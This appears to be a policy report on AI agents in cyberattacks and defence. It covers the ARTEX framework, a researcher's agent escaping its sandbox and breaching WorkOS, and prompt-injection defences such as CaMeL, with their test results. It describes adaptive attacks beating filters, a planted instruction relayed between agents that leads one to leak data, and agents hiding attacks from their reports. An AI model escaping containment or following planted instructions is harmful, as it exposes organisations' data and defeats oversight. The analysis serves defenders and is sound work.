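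*ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that criminals were using ARTEX, the best-known framework, within weeks of its release. A user called Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026 for authorised security testing. On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to breach a South Korean finance company. The developer then closed the source code, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies.

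Microsoft saw attackers use ARTEX to search GitHub for leaked keys, and one agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. CrowdStrike saw a group linked to China use ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies, in 11 days. That figure includes targets whether or not the attackers broke in. A person still steered the agents at important points.

CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, reported "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA wrote that the frameworks increased the speed and scale of intrusions but did not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they targeted. Attackers could pursue more organisations and try more routes into each one. The alert does not mention prompt injection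 or hijacked embedded agents.

CISA has not published a count of the incidents. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered such breaches (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice disclosed breaches in the weeks before the alert, but the timing alone doesn't show that attackers used agents in them.

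The NCSC reached a similar conclusion about British incidents. It found that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks are cheap, search exhaustively and learn quickly from failure, but they are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

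Some attacks are already exceptions to "nothing new". Greig cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn, another framework, to discover a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) while breaching universities in Asia. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes Google's report that a framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself. CISA's description may therefore fit most attacks but not those by the most capable groups.

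It may also become outdated quickly. On 1 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the institute had not planted a flaw in the test network, so the models had to find their own way in.

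Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls the recent attacks a "new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". This need not contradict CISA's alert, because an old technique, sped up, can defeat a defence that depends on a person responding in time. A security team that checks its alerts every morning could once have stopped many data thefts, but it can't stop one that takes five minutes.

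### Why faster attackers make an agent's flaws more costly

The risk from a flaw in an embedded agent depends on whether attackers find it before someone fixes it. Suppose a vendor accidentally leaves an agent's connector open to the internet and takes 30 days to notice and close it. If attackers take 300 days on average to find such an opening, and are equally likely to find it on any day, they have about a 10% chance of finding it in time (1 − e^(−30/300)). If attackers use agents that cut the average search to 30 days, the chance rises to 63%. The vendor would then have to close the opening within three days to bring the chance back to 10%.

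Vendors often take much longer than that. SalesBleed stayed open for about two months after Salesforce learned of it, and LiteLLM's exposed key still worked after five months. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Agents also give attackers more credentials to steal. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose a utility's vendors hold 50 credentials for its systems, and adding agents brings the total to 60. Suppose also that each credential's chance of being stolen in a year was 1% before attackers had agents and is 10% now.

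| | Expected thefts a year, slower attackers | Expected thefts a year, faster attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 credentials, no embedded agents | 0.5 | 5 |
| 60 credentials, with embedded agents | 0.6 | 6 |
| Added by embedded agents | 0.1 | 1 |

Embedded agents account for one sixth of the thefts in both columns, so ordinary weaknesses still matter most. But when attackers are faster, the same agents add ten times as many thefts, even though their code and permissions have not changed.

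A breach at Airbyte, whose connectors copy data between software products, shows how the two risks can combine. On 16 November 2026, an attacker exploited two weaknesses in public endpoints, the addresses at which Airbyte's software accepts requests, and accessed credentials that customers had stored there. In *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026), chief executive Michel Tricot says he believes the breach was part of a wave of attacks by autonomous agents, though he does not present this as a finding. Airbyte restored most of its service within four days, but its MCP service was still offline on 3 December while the company tested its security. A customer's agent that depended on the MCP service would have lost it for more than two weeks.

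### The WorkOS breach

The October 2026 breach at WorkOS, the login supplier, was unintentional. A security researcher was using ARTEX to test the hacking ability of AI models when the agent escaped its closed test environment, as models from several large developers had done earlier that year. The agent found an internal tool that WorkOS's sales and support staff used to look up customer accounts.

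WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes four failed controls:

- Access settings left the tool's programming interface open to the internet.
- The interface accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for tests on their own computers.
- Nothing limited the rate of requests, so the agent could copy records in bulk.
- Monitoring missed the agent for five days. It first got in on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed on 30 October, after the bulk copying had ended, because an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

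The agent reached business contacts, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached the company's login services. An outside forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible. The claim that nobody else has the data is less well supported, because it rests on the researcher's statement that they deleted the data and never shared it.

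WorkOS concluded that the four controls would have limited or prevented the breach. This supports the view that the breach had ordinary causes, since a patient amateur could have exploited the same mistakes. The breach is also weak evidence about embedded agents, because the agent involved belonged to an outsider and the breach could have happened even if WorkOS's tool contained no AI.

But the agent did change who could cause such a breach. The researcher was testing models and had no plan to break into WorkOS. Companies could usually assume that intruders wanted something from them and would have little interest in an ordinary sales tool. An escaped agent may attack a system simply because it is reachable.

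### What "AI-linked" can mean

Northflank and Trigger.dev, two companies that run software for other developers, disclosed breaches within days of WorkOS disclosing its own. Arghire (2026) grouped all three as AI-linked in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, although AI played a different role in each.

| | WorkOS | Northflank | Trigger.dev |
|---|---|---|---|
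| Who got in | A researcher's escaped agent | Unidentified attackers | An unidentified attacker |
| What they reached | Sales and support records | Customers' environment variables | Environment variables of some customers |
| Way in | An exposed tool with a predictable credential | Undisclosed as of 31 October | An exploit that the company blocked but did not describe |
| Link to AI | An agent carried out the intrusion | Intruders used customers' AI keys | None in the company's disclosure |

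Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. On 30 October, the hosting company Northflank (2026) told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all of their environment variables. Its staff had reviewed the first alert within a minute and changed network settings 18 minutes later. This did not protect the keys, though it is unclear how long the attackers had been inside by then. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz had counted at least nine similar platforms attacked in October. One of them may have been Railway, another hosting company, where an intruder decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, according to Railway's *Incident Report* (2026).

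The intruders at Northflank were after AI, or at least used it, and a company that uses no AI has no AI keys to steal. For Trigger.dev, Allam (2026) reported in *Security Disclosure* only that an attacker had gained access to some customers' variables, so the case for calling that breach AI-linked rests mostly on its timing.

A breach at Fireworks AI, an AI supplier to the workplace software company Notion, is better evidence that AI features create new exposure. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be traced to a particular customer. The harm appears to have been small, but without its AI features, Notion would have had no chat transcripts at Fireworks to lose.

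### One in eight AI breaches

The widely repeated statistic that agents account for one in eight reported AI breaches comes from a survey by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. Accounts of the survey usually give a sample of 250 IT and security leaders, but HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers to more than 500 security professionals. Whatever the sample size, some respondents may be unaware of a breach, choose not to report it, or be unsure whether an agent caused it.

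The bigger problem is the denominator, which includes only breaches that involved AI. Suppose 400 of a year's 10,000 breaches involve AI, and 50 of those involve agents. Agents then account for one in eight AI breaches but only one in 200 breaches overall.

The statistic also leaves out how many agents are in use. A one-in-eight share of breaches would suggest that agents are unusually dangerous if they make up one in 20 of an organisation's AI systems, but safer than other AI systems if they make up one in three. And the figure gives a stolen contact list the same weight as an attacker taking over an administrator account.

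### Independent counts and a sound comparison

Independent data on attacks are sparse and hard to reconcile. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) wrote that on 3 November experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The accounts may differ because victims reported those attacks late or because officials were measuring different things.

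Incident-response companies provide the closest thing to a count. Greig reported that they told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. These companies see only the victims who hire them, and the figure does not separate breaches that involved AI from the rest or show whether the victims had embedded agents.

A sound comparison would follow customers of the same product, some with the agent on and some with it off, and record every breach in both groups. Both groups would need the same monitoring, because a customer that watches its agent closely will discover more incidents. Investigators would also have to record whether the agent let the attacker in, widened the damage or was only running at the time. Vendors could start with gradual rollouts, in which some customers get an agent months before others.

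Measuring how much agents add to breach risk would take a large study. If 1% of customers without agents suffer a breach each year and agents raise that to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year. They would also need customers of several vendors, because one breach at a shared vendor could affect thousands of customers and would reveal little about the usual risk. Vendors know which customers have switched agents on, and victims and investigators know about the breaches, but nobody appears to have published the two sets of records together.

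### What defenders gain

Agents also help defenders, with the best results in finding software flaws. In August 2025, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for automated security systems. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and fixed 43 of them. Models have improved greatly since then. Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic also helped defenders in a sense, because the company had invited such tests.

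Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers, had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The total doesn't show how many of those flaws AI found, or how many of them attackers would have exploited. WorkOS has since started running ARTEX against its own internet-facing systems, which could find the next exposed tool before an outsider's agent does.

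The evidence for everyday defensive work, such as sorting alerts or installing patches, is weaker. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, describe 16 defensive uses of agents, including tracing software components and repairing systems during an attack. They base their argument on what agents could do, not on measured results.

Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI agents to help attackers more than defenders at first. An attacker's agent gets a clear sign when an attack works, so it can keep trying until one does. A defender's agent often has no clear sign of success, and it works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause an outage. Finding flaws is an exception, because an agent can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it on a test copy. Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports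 for human analysts, and judge other jobs partly by how easily staff can reverse a mistake.

### Whether small operators benefit

Small operators get some of these benefits without doing anything, because a SaaS vendor that finds a flaw can fix it for all its customers. But a water utility with two IT employees still has to update the software and equipment it runs itself. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws.

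Suppose the utility's two IT employees can test and install 40 updates a month. If the number released rises from 30 to 100, the backlog will grow by 60 every month. Large companies can hire more staff or automate the work, but Koch notes that smaller ones often lack round-the-clock monitoring and an established process for handling vulnerabilities. Koch is writing about European businesses, but many small U.S. utilities have the same gaps.

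A growing backlog of uninstalled fixes is more dangerous when attackers have agents, because the agents can use published security notices to find the flaws. Koch cites an experiment in which an agent exploited a substantial share of a small set of known flaws after researchers gave it the public descriptions. Cheap agents also make it worthwhile to attack organisations that were once too small to target, so a small utility could face more attacks while it waits to install fixes that AI helped produce.

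## Which defences work, and who can apply them?

The most reliable defences limit what an agent can do after someone has fooled it. Training and filters make a prompt injection less likely to succeed, but attackers who study them usually get through. Designs that keep outside text away from the model that plans the work protect better, but they prevent the agent from doing some useful tasks. Vendors control most of these defences. An operator mainly controls the permissions it grants, the systems the agent connects to, and its readiness to work without the agent.

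### Training and filters

Model providers use examples of planted instructions to train their models to ignore them. Software vendors add reminders, such as repeating the user's request after the text of an email. They also run filters, usually smaller models that score incoming text for signs of an attack. All these methods still depend on a model to tell instructions from data.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences of this kind. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting a model to break its own rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, often using fixed lists of known attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

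Repeating the user's request had held the success rate of known attacks to as little as 1%, but attacks adapted to that defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapting the attacks also raised their success rate from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections. They got past PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters, 71% of the time. The automated attacks used each filter's confidence score, which criminals often can't see. But participants in a contest of more than 500 people also got past the defences, even with limited feedback.

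Those results are more than a year old, and some newer models resist attacks much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. PromptArmor's later tests found even wider gaps between newer models.

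The contest gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of real-world risk. But successes kept rising in step with attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

Gray Swan, which runs the contest, repeated it several times through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also set up a three-week contest against production agents, meaning models together with the software around them. The results should give a better idea of how much protection vendors add.

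A strict filter can also stop an agent from doing its job. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested filters on two older models, using both fixed attacks and newly generated ones. With PIGuard in front of GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks on software-repository tasks never succeeded. Generated attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% without a defence. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 65% to 30%, and on everyday personal tasks it fell from 40% to 5%.

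Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues concluded that they are easy to add and can block unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a small utility receives. Filters also give the vendor a record of attempted attacks. But a vendor shouldn't give an agent wider permissions just because it has a filter.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

A more dependable approach is to decide what the agent may do before it reads anything a stranger wrote. A simple version appeared in *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of test tasks and attacks that many later studies use. The model first picks the tools it needs for a request, and the software withholds the rest. If the model picks only "read email" for a summary, the agent can't send money, even if an email contains instructions to do so.

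Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, goes further. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent between two models. One plans the work but never sees outside text, and the other reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Suppose a planner at the water utility asks an agent to find the latest email from a bearing supplier and put its delivery date on work order 512.

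1. The planning model reads only the request and a list of tools. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the date, update the order.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model doesn't see the text.
3. The second model reads the email and returns one value, a date.
4. The interpreter tags that value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the value inherits the tags.
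5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy. The policy might let a date from a supplier's email into the delivery field but never let an account number from an email into a payment.

If the email also contains the instruction "cancel all pump repairs", no repairs are cancelled, because the program has no step for cancelling anything. The most harm the email can do here is to supply a false date.

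In the original tests, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The CaMeL agent used about 2.8 times as much text, which raises the cost of running it. No attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. Two others were counted as successful, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). In one, a user told the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had written the document. The other was counted only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which triggered the benchmark's scoring rule.

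Later tests found larger drops in task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on multi-step professional tasks with CaMeL's separation on but no policies. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Garby and colleagues turned the policies on for AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL then blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% on GPT-5.2 without policies. That test had only 16 different tasks, so the margin of error is wide. The gap is still plausible because many banking tasks involve acting on a bill or a letter, which a strict policy forbids.

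CaMeL's protection also depends on several assumptions:

- **The user's request is trustworthy.** If an employee pastes a stranger's email into the request, the planning model reads it as an instruction.
- **The labels and policies are right.** Someone has to decide which sources count as trusted and which values may go where.
- **The agent can plan before it reads.** "Do whatever this email asks" doesn't fit. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance.
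- **The harm comes from an action.** CaMeL doesn't stop a doctored manual from producing a misleading summary, so it would not have protected the tired grid engineer.

### Systems that build on CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL marks a value as secret if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if the secret causes the program to leave it alone, although an observer could learn just as much from the lack of a change. Their own system, RANDORI, runs on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that its tracking rules are correct.

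RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Part of the improvement comes from letting the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance. Both successful attacks exploited these approvals and were repeats of the same case, in which the user asks the agent to pay according to a file that the attacker has rewritten. No tracking system can distinguish a false invoice from a real one if the user has asked the agent to pay what the invoice says. The attack fails without advance approvals, but on another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing them cut completed tasks from 75% to 62.5%.

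CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each ran CaMeL, hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the agents to send a coworker a summary of the applicants. The first two agents handled the instruction safely as data, but the second included it in a written request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

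Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point on the two strongest models. But attacks on GPT-5.5 also had a zero success rate without CaMeL, so they were evidently too weak to test multi-CaMeL. The better argument for it is that planted text has no route into the instruction channel.

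CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. In one of its examples, a security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after an hour of work. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan and sends the plan back for repair if any path skips the approval. A utility could likewise require approval before an agent takes a pump out of service. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

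An operator can't add CaMeL to a vendor's agent, because the vendor would have to rewrite the agent around it.

### Controls outside the model

Other controls do not depend on how the model works, and most are older than AI. They limit the damage an agent can do if it is fooled.

**Least privilege**, which gives an account only the permissions its task requires, reduces the damage from any hijacking. For example, a token with fewer permissions on LiteLLM's agent platform would have limited the October breach.

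**Short-lived credentials** expire quickly, so a thief can't use an old copy. They would have helped less in the Drift breach, since an attacker who also holds a refresh token can keep requesting new access tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents also prove their identity cryptographically before each privileged call, which would make a copied token useless by itself.

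**Authorisation at each action** stops software from relying on a permission that an administrator has withdrawn. Software can also check the details of the action. Progent, for example, compares every tool call with a list of rules and can work with an existing agent. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small, older model, the average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. However, the share of tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that builds agent-security tools, but they acknowledge that a stronger attack might succeed.

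**Approved tool lists** stop an agent from adding a malicious or lookalike tool. The list should lock the version of each tool, including its description. If a connector runs on someone else's server, its owner can still change what it does without changing its name.

**Isolation** keeps one compromised agent from reaching others. It would have blocked Costello's attack on ServiceNow's product, in which one agent found a more powerful one and passed it the attacker's instructions. The joint guidance also advises keeping agents where they can't write to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't erase the record of what it did.

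**Spending and action limits** stop mass changes. An agent that can alter a record every two seconds would reach a daily limit of 40 changes in 80 seconds. The limit would not stop an attacker who wants only one change, such as a new bank account for a large supplier.

**Reversible changes** let staff repair records afterwards, but they can't recover stolen data or undo what a crew has already done to a pump. They seem to be rare. In a survey of 1,625 IT and security leaders for Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026), 88% wanted a way to undo an agent's specific actions without resetting the whole system, and none said they had one. Rubrik sells recovery software, and a result of zero in a sample this large is suspicious, since many products keep some history of changes. Still, restoring one field is much simpler than tracing everything an agent did across several products.

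Chu argues that a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part. For example, a filter on incoming email won't detect that a connector's owner has rewritten a tool description. Chu divided the field into 28 combinations of component and timescale and found no published defence for seven of them, including three in which researchers had already documented attacks.

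### Human approval

A person who checks an agent's action before it happens can stop almost any kind of failure, including payment of a convincing false invoice. How well this works depends on what the person sees and how much time they have.

An agent's own account of its actions isn't enough for an approver. In 34 of the contest's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no visible sign of trouble, so an approver who read only "I've updated the order as requested" would miss a successful attack. Ordinary software should generate the approval screen and show the old value, the new value and the source document. The software also has to verify who is approving, since ServiceNow's product accepted an impostor's click as an administrator's.

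Approval fatigue, in which people faced with too many requests stop reading them, is plausible but hard to quantify. Narisetty and colleagues list it as a weakness of systems that ask the user to confirm risky steps, but they don't measure it. Rubrik Zero Labs found that 81% of respondents said agents took more time to audit and monitor than they were supposed to save. This suggests that managers consider the workload heavy, but it doesn't measure how many bad requests people approve.

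Human approval probably works better when an agent asks for it less often. If an agent sends a supervisor 300 requests a day and each gets 30 seconds, the supervisor spends two and a half hours on them and examines none closely. If it asks only about the 15 actions that would be damaging or hard to reverse, the supervisor can spend ten minutes on each in the same time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent.

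### Redesigning a maintenance agent

Suppose a large water utility has an agent that reads supplier emails and updates maintenance orders. The details and numbers below are invented, but attackers or researchers have exploited the same weaknesses elsewhere.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the email | The model that also changes orders | A model with no tools, which returns an order number and a delivery date |
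| Accepted senders | Anyone | Verified addresses of suppliers with open orders |
| Orders within reach | All 6,000 | The one order named, if it belongs to that supplier |
| Permitted changes | Any field, plus new orders and cancellations | Delivery date only |
| Credential | A key with no expiry date | A token for one order that lasts ten minutes |
| Limits | None | One change per email and 40 a day without approval |
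| Approval | None | A planner approves date changes of more than 14 days and any change affecting a critical pump |
| Outgoing email | To any address | None |
| Undo | Last night's backup | The old date, saved with each change |

Suppose an attacker sends an email that looks like a recall notice and tells the agent to take four pumps out of service and reply with a list of the utility's equipment. The old agent might do both. In the new design, the software rejects the email because the sender isn't a known supplier. If the attacker has broken into a real supplier's mailbox, the email passes that check, but the reading model can return only an order number and a date. The software can't pass on a request to stop a pump, and the agent can't send the equipment list.

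The attacker can still supply a false date. For an ordinary part, the agent would accept a delay of up to 14 days without human approval, and a crew might arrive to find no part. The attacker could do the same with that supplier's other orders, up to the daily limit. For a critical pump, a planner would see the change and could phone the supplier.

The redesign also means the agent can do less useful work. If a supplier emails to say that a seal has been discontinued, suggests a substitute and offers a new date, the agent now passes the email to a planner, whereas before it could change the part and rebook the crew itself.

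If the utility gets 100 supplier emails a day and a planner needs four minutes to handle each one by hand, the work takes 400 minutes without an agent. The old agent handled 90 of them, leaving the planner 40 minutes of work. The new agent handles 60 alone, half of which need no change because they only confirm the existing date. It sends another 25 to the planner for approval, at a minute each, and the planner handles the other 15 by hand, for a total of 85 minutes a day. That is 45 minutes more than with the old agent, but over five hours less than with no agent.

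### Who can apply each control

The utility could make most of these changes itself if it had built the agent. If the agent is part of a SaaS product, the vendor has to make many of them.

| Control | Model provider | SaaS vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | Does it | Chooses the model | Rarely has a say |
| Filters | May supply them | Installs and adjusts them | Can filter its own incoming email |
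| Separating instructions from data | Supplies the models | Designs the agent this way | Only for agents it builds |
| Least privilege | Limits its own staff and systems | Decides which permissions customers can restrict | Chooses among them, and restricts accounts in its own systems |
| Short-lived credentials | Issues keys to vendors | Stores and renews customers' tokens | Sets expiry dates where its systems allow, and revokes tokens |
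| Authorisation at each action | No access to the customer's records | Builds the check | Can add checks in databases it runs |
| Approved tools | Only for tools it hosts | Sets the list | Can refuse or disconnect connectors |
| Isolation | Separates its customers | Separates agents and customers | Keeps agents away from OT and other sensitive systems |
| Spending and action limits | Can cap use of the model | Can cap actions | Can cap requests to its own databases |
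| Reversible changes | None | Keeps a history and an undo function | Keeps its own backups |
| Human approval | None | Builds the approval step | Decides who approves, and gives them time |

An operator has the most control where a connector links the agent to the operator's own systems. If the utility runs the asset database, it can give the ticketing agent an account that can read only pump histories and make at most 40 changes a day, even if it can't see the agent's instructions. Those limits hold whatever the vendor or the model provider does, but they don't protect data already inside the vendor's product.

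When a vendor runs the agent, the customer often can't inspect its standing instructions, the exact model, the filter settings or the full text the model read. The customer may also have no setting that would help, as with EchoLeak. In Rubrik's survey, only 23% of leaders claimed complete oversight of the agents in their systems, and even that figure is probably too high because many companies can't list the agents their vendors run.

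### Contracts, manual work and revocation

A contract can give a customer some of the information and choices that the product doesn't. The most useful terms would address problems that have already occurred:

- The vendor leaves new agents switched off until the customer turns them on, and gives notice before it changes the model or adds a tool.
- The vendor keeps a record of each run, including the documents the agent read and the tools it called, and hands it over after an incident.
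- The vendor tells customers within a fixed number of hours if someone may have stolen their tokens, which Salesloft's first notice about Drift failed to do.
- The customer can export its records in a format that another product can read.

A contract doesn't stop an attack, and compensation arrives long after the damage. A small utility may also have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Several utilities buying together would have a better chance of changing them.

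An exit plan makes a utility's threat to leave its vendor believable. The utility would export its maintenance records every month, load them into another product at least once to check that they work, and know how long a full move would take. Moving protects the utility if the vendor goes out of business or won't fix a flaw, but takes far too long to help during an attack. The new product may also run on the same AI model.

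Manual procedures let an organization keep working for the first few days without the affected software. The water utility would need a recent printed list of critical pumps and due repairs, paper work orders, and phone numbers for crews and suppliers. Staff need to practise these procedures, perhaps by working one day a year with the ticketing product switched off. The practice would also show whether job cuts have left the utility without people who know how to do the work.

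Revoking tokens is the one emergency step an operator can often take without the vendor. It requires an up-to-date list of every connection, the name of someone who can cut each one at any hour, and a note of what will stop working when they do. The operator should revoke the token in its own database, where the change takes effect even if the attacker controls the vendor's systems. It should also look for separate API keys, which Salesloft couldn't revoke for its customers.

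A fast response helps only if someone notices the intruder. The Drift attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases too fast for anyone to respond once the copying began. But an alert on the attacker's unusual activity in the days before could have prevented the export if Cloudflare had revoked the attacker's access the same day.

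## What do U.S. rules ask of vendors, agencies and operators?

U.S. rules impose few requirements on vendors specifically for building agents into their products. The main federal documents on agent security from 2026 are voluntary. The binding rules are older and cover cybersecurity in general. Most of them apply to the operator or agency that buys the software, which must then secure protections from the vendor by contract. Health-data law is the clearest exception, because it binds some vendors directly.

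### The May 2026 guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance by six agencies of five countries, is advice. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the dangers into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs, or from an attacker who impersonates it.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way people set an agent up, for example by adding a component nobody has vetted.
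- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or when an attacker manipulates it.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and data.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish why an agent acted or who should answer for it.

The structural category is the least familiar. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly replan the same job until their computers run short of capacity. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions spread through the group. No single fault explains the outcome, so a buyer who checked each component separately could miss the danger.

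The agencies' design advice is mainly for developers, while their advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. A utility that buys a finished product can use the design advice only as a list of questions for the vendor. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider dropping a low-value process, which may be safer than automating it with an agent.

Their most restrictive recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet they begin the same document by saying that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". They give no examples or numbers for that claim, so it is weak evidence of how widely operators have adopted agents.

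Both statements can be true, because an agent can do a low-risk job inside a critical organisation, such as summarising old tickets for a grid operator. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, and an agent that did only low-risk work would rarely need either. They evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work than they advise. The announcement that CISA (2026) sent to its subscribers is even softer, because it warns against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems but leaves out the recommendation to use them only for low-risk tasks.

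The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they advise organisations to rate each action by its likelihood, its impact and how easily staff can reverse it. By that standard, the water utility's agent could book a crew for a routine repair but would need a person's approval to take a critical pump out of service.

### The October 2026 guidance on tests and rogue agents

NIST, NSA and CISA published the second document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), after the summer's escapes from test environments. It sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies write that it "may also apply to deployers".

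The agencies recommend building the test environment, or sandbox, from computers that testers use once and discard, with a strict list of permitted network addresses and a quick way to shut an agent down. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in its configuration. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Outsiders can report an intrusion only if they notice it, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

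Johnson called the document the government's most detailed advice on sandboxes. He reported that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Their estimate is speculative, but it helps explain why the agencies want outside auditors and caution against relying only on AI to watch AI. The president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read.

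The document has limited relevance to hijacked embedded agents. It deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. A footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. The WorkOS breach, in which a researcher's agent escaped its sandbox, therefore fits the definition. An attack like EchoLeak doesn't, and neither does a false work order caused by a doctored PDF. Both would count as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, subject to whatever reporting rules already apply.

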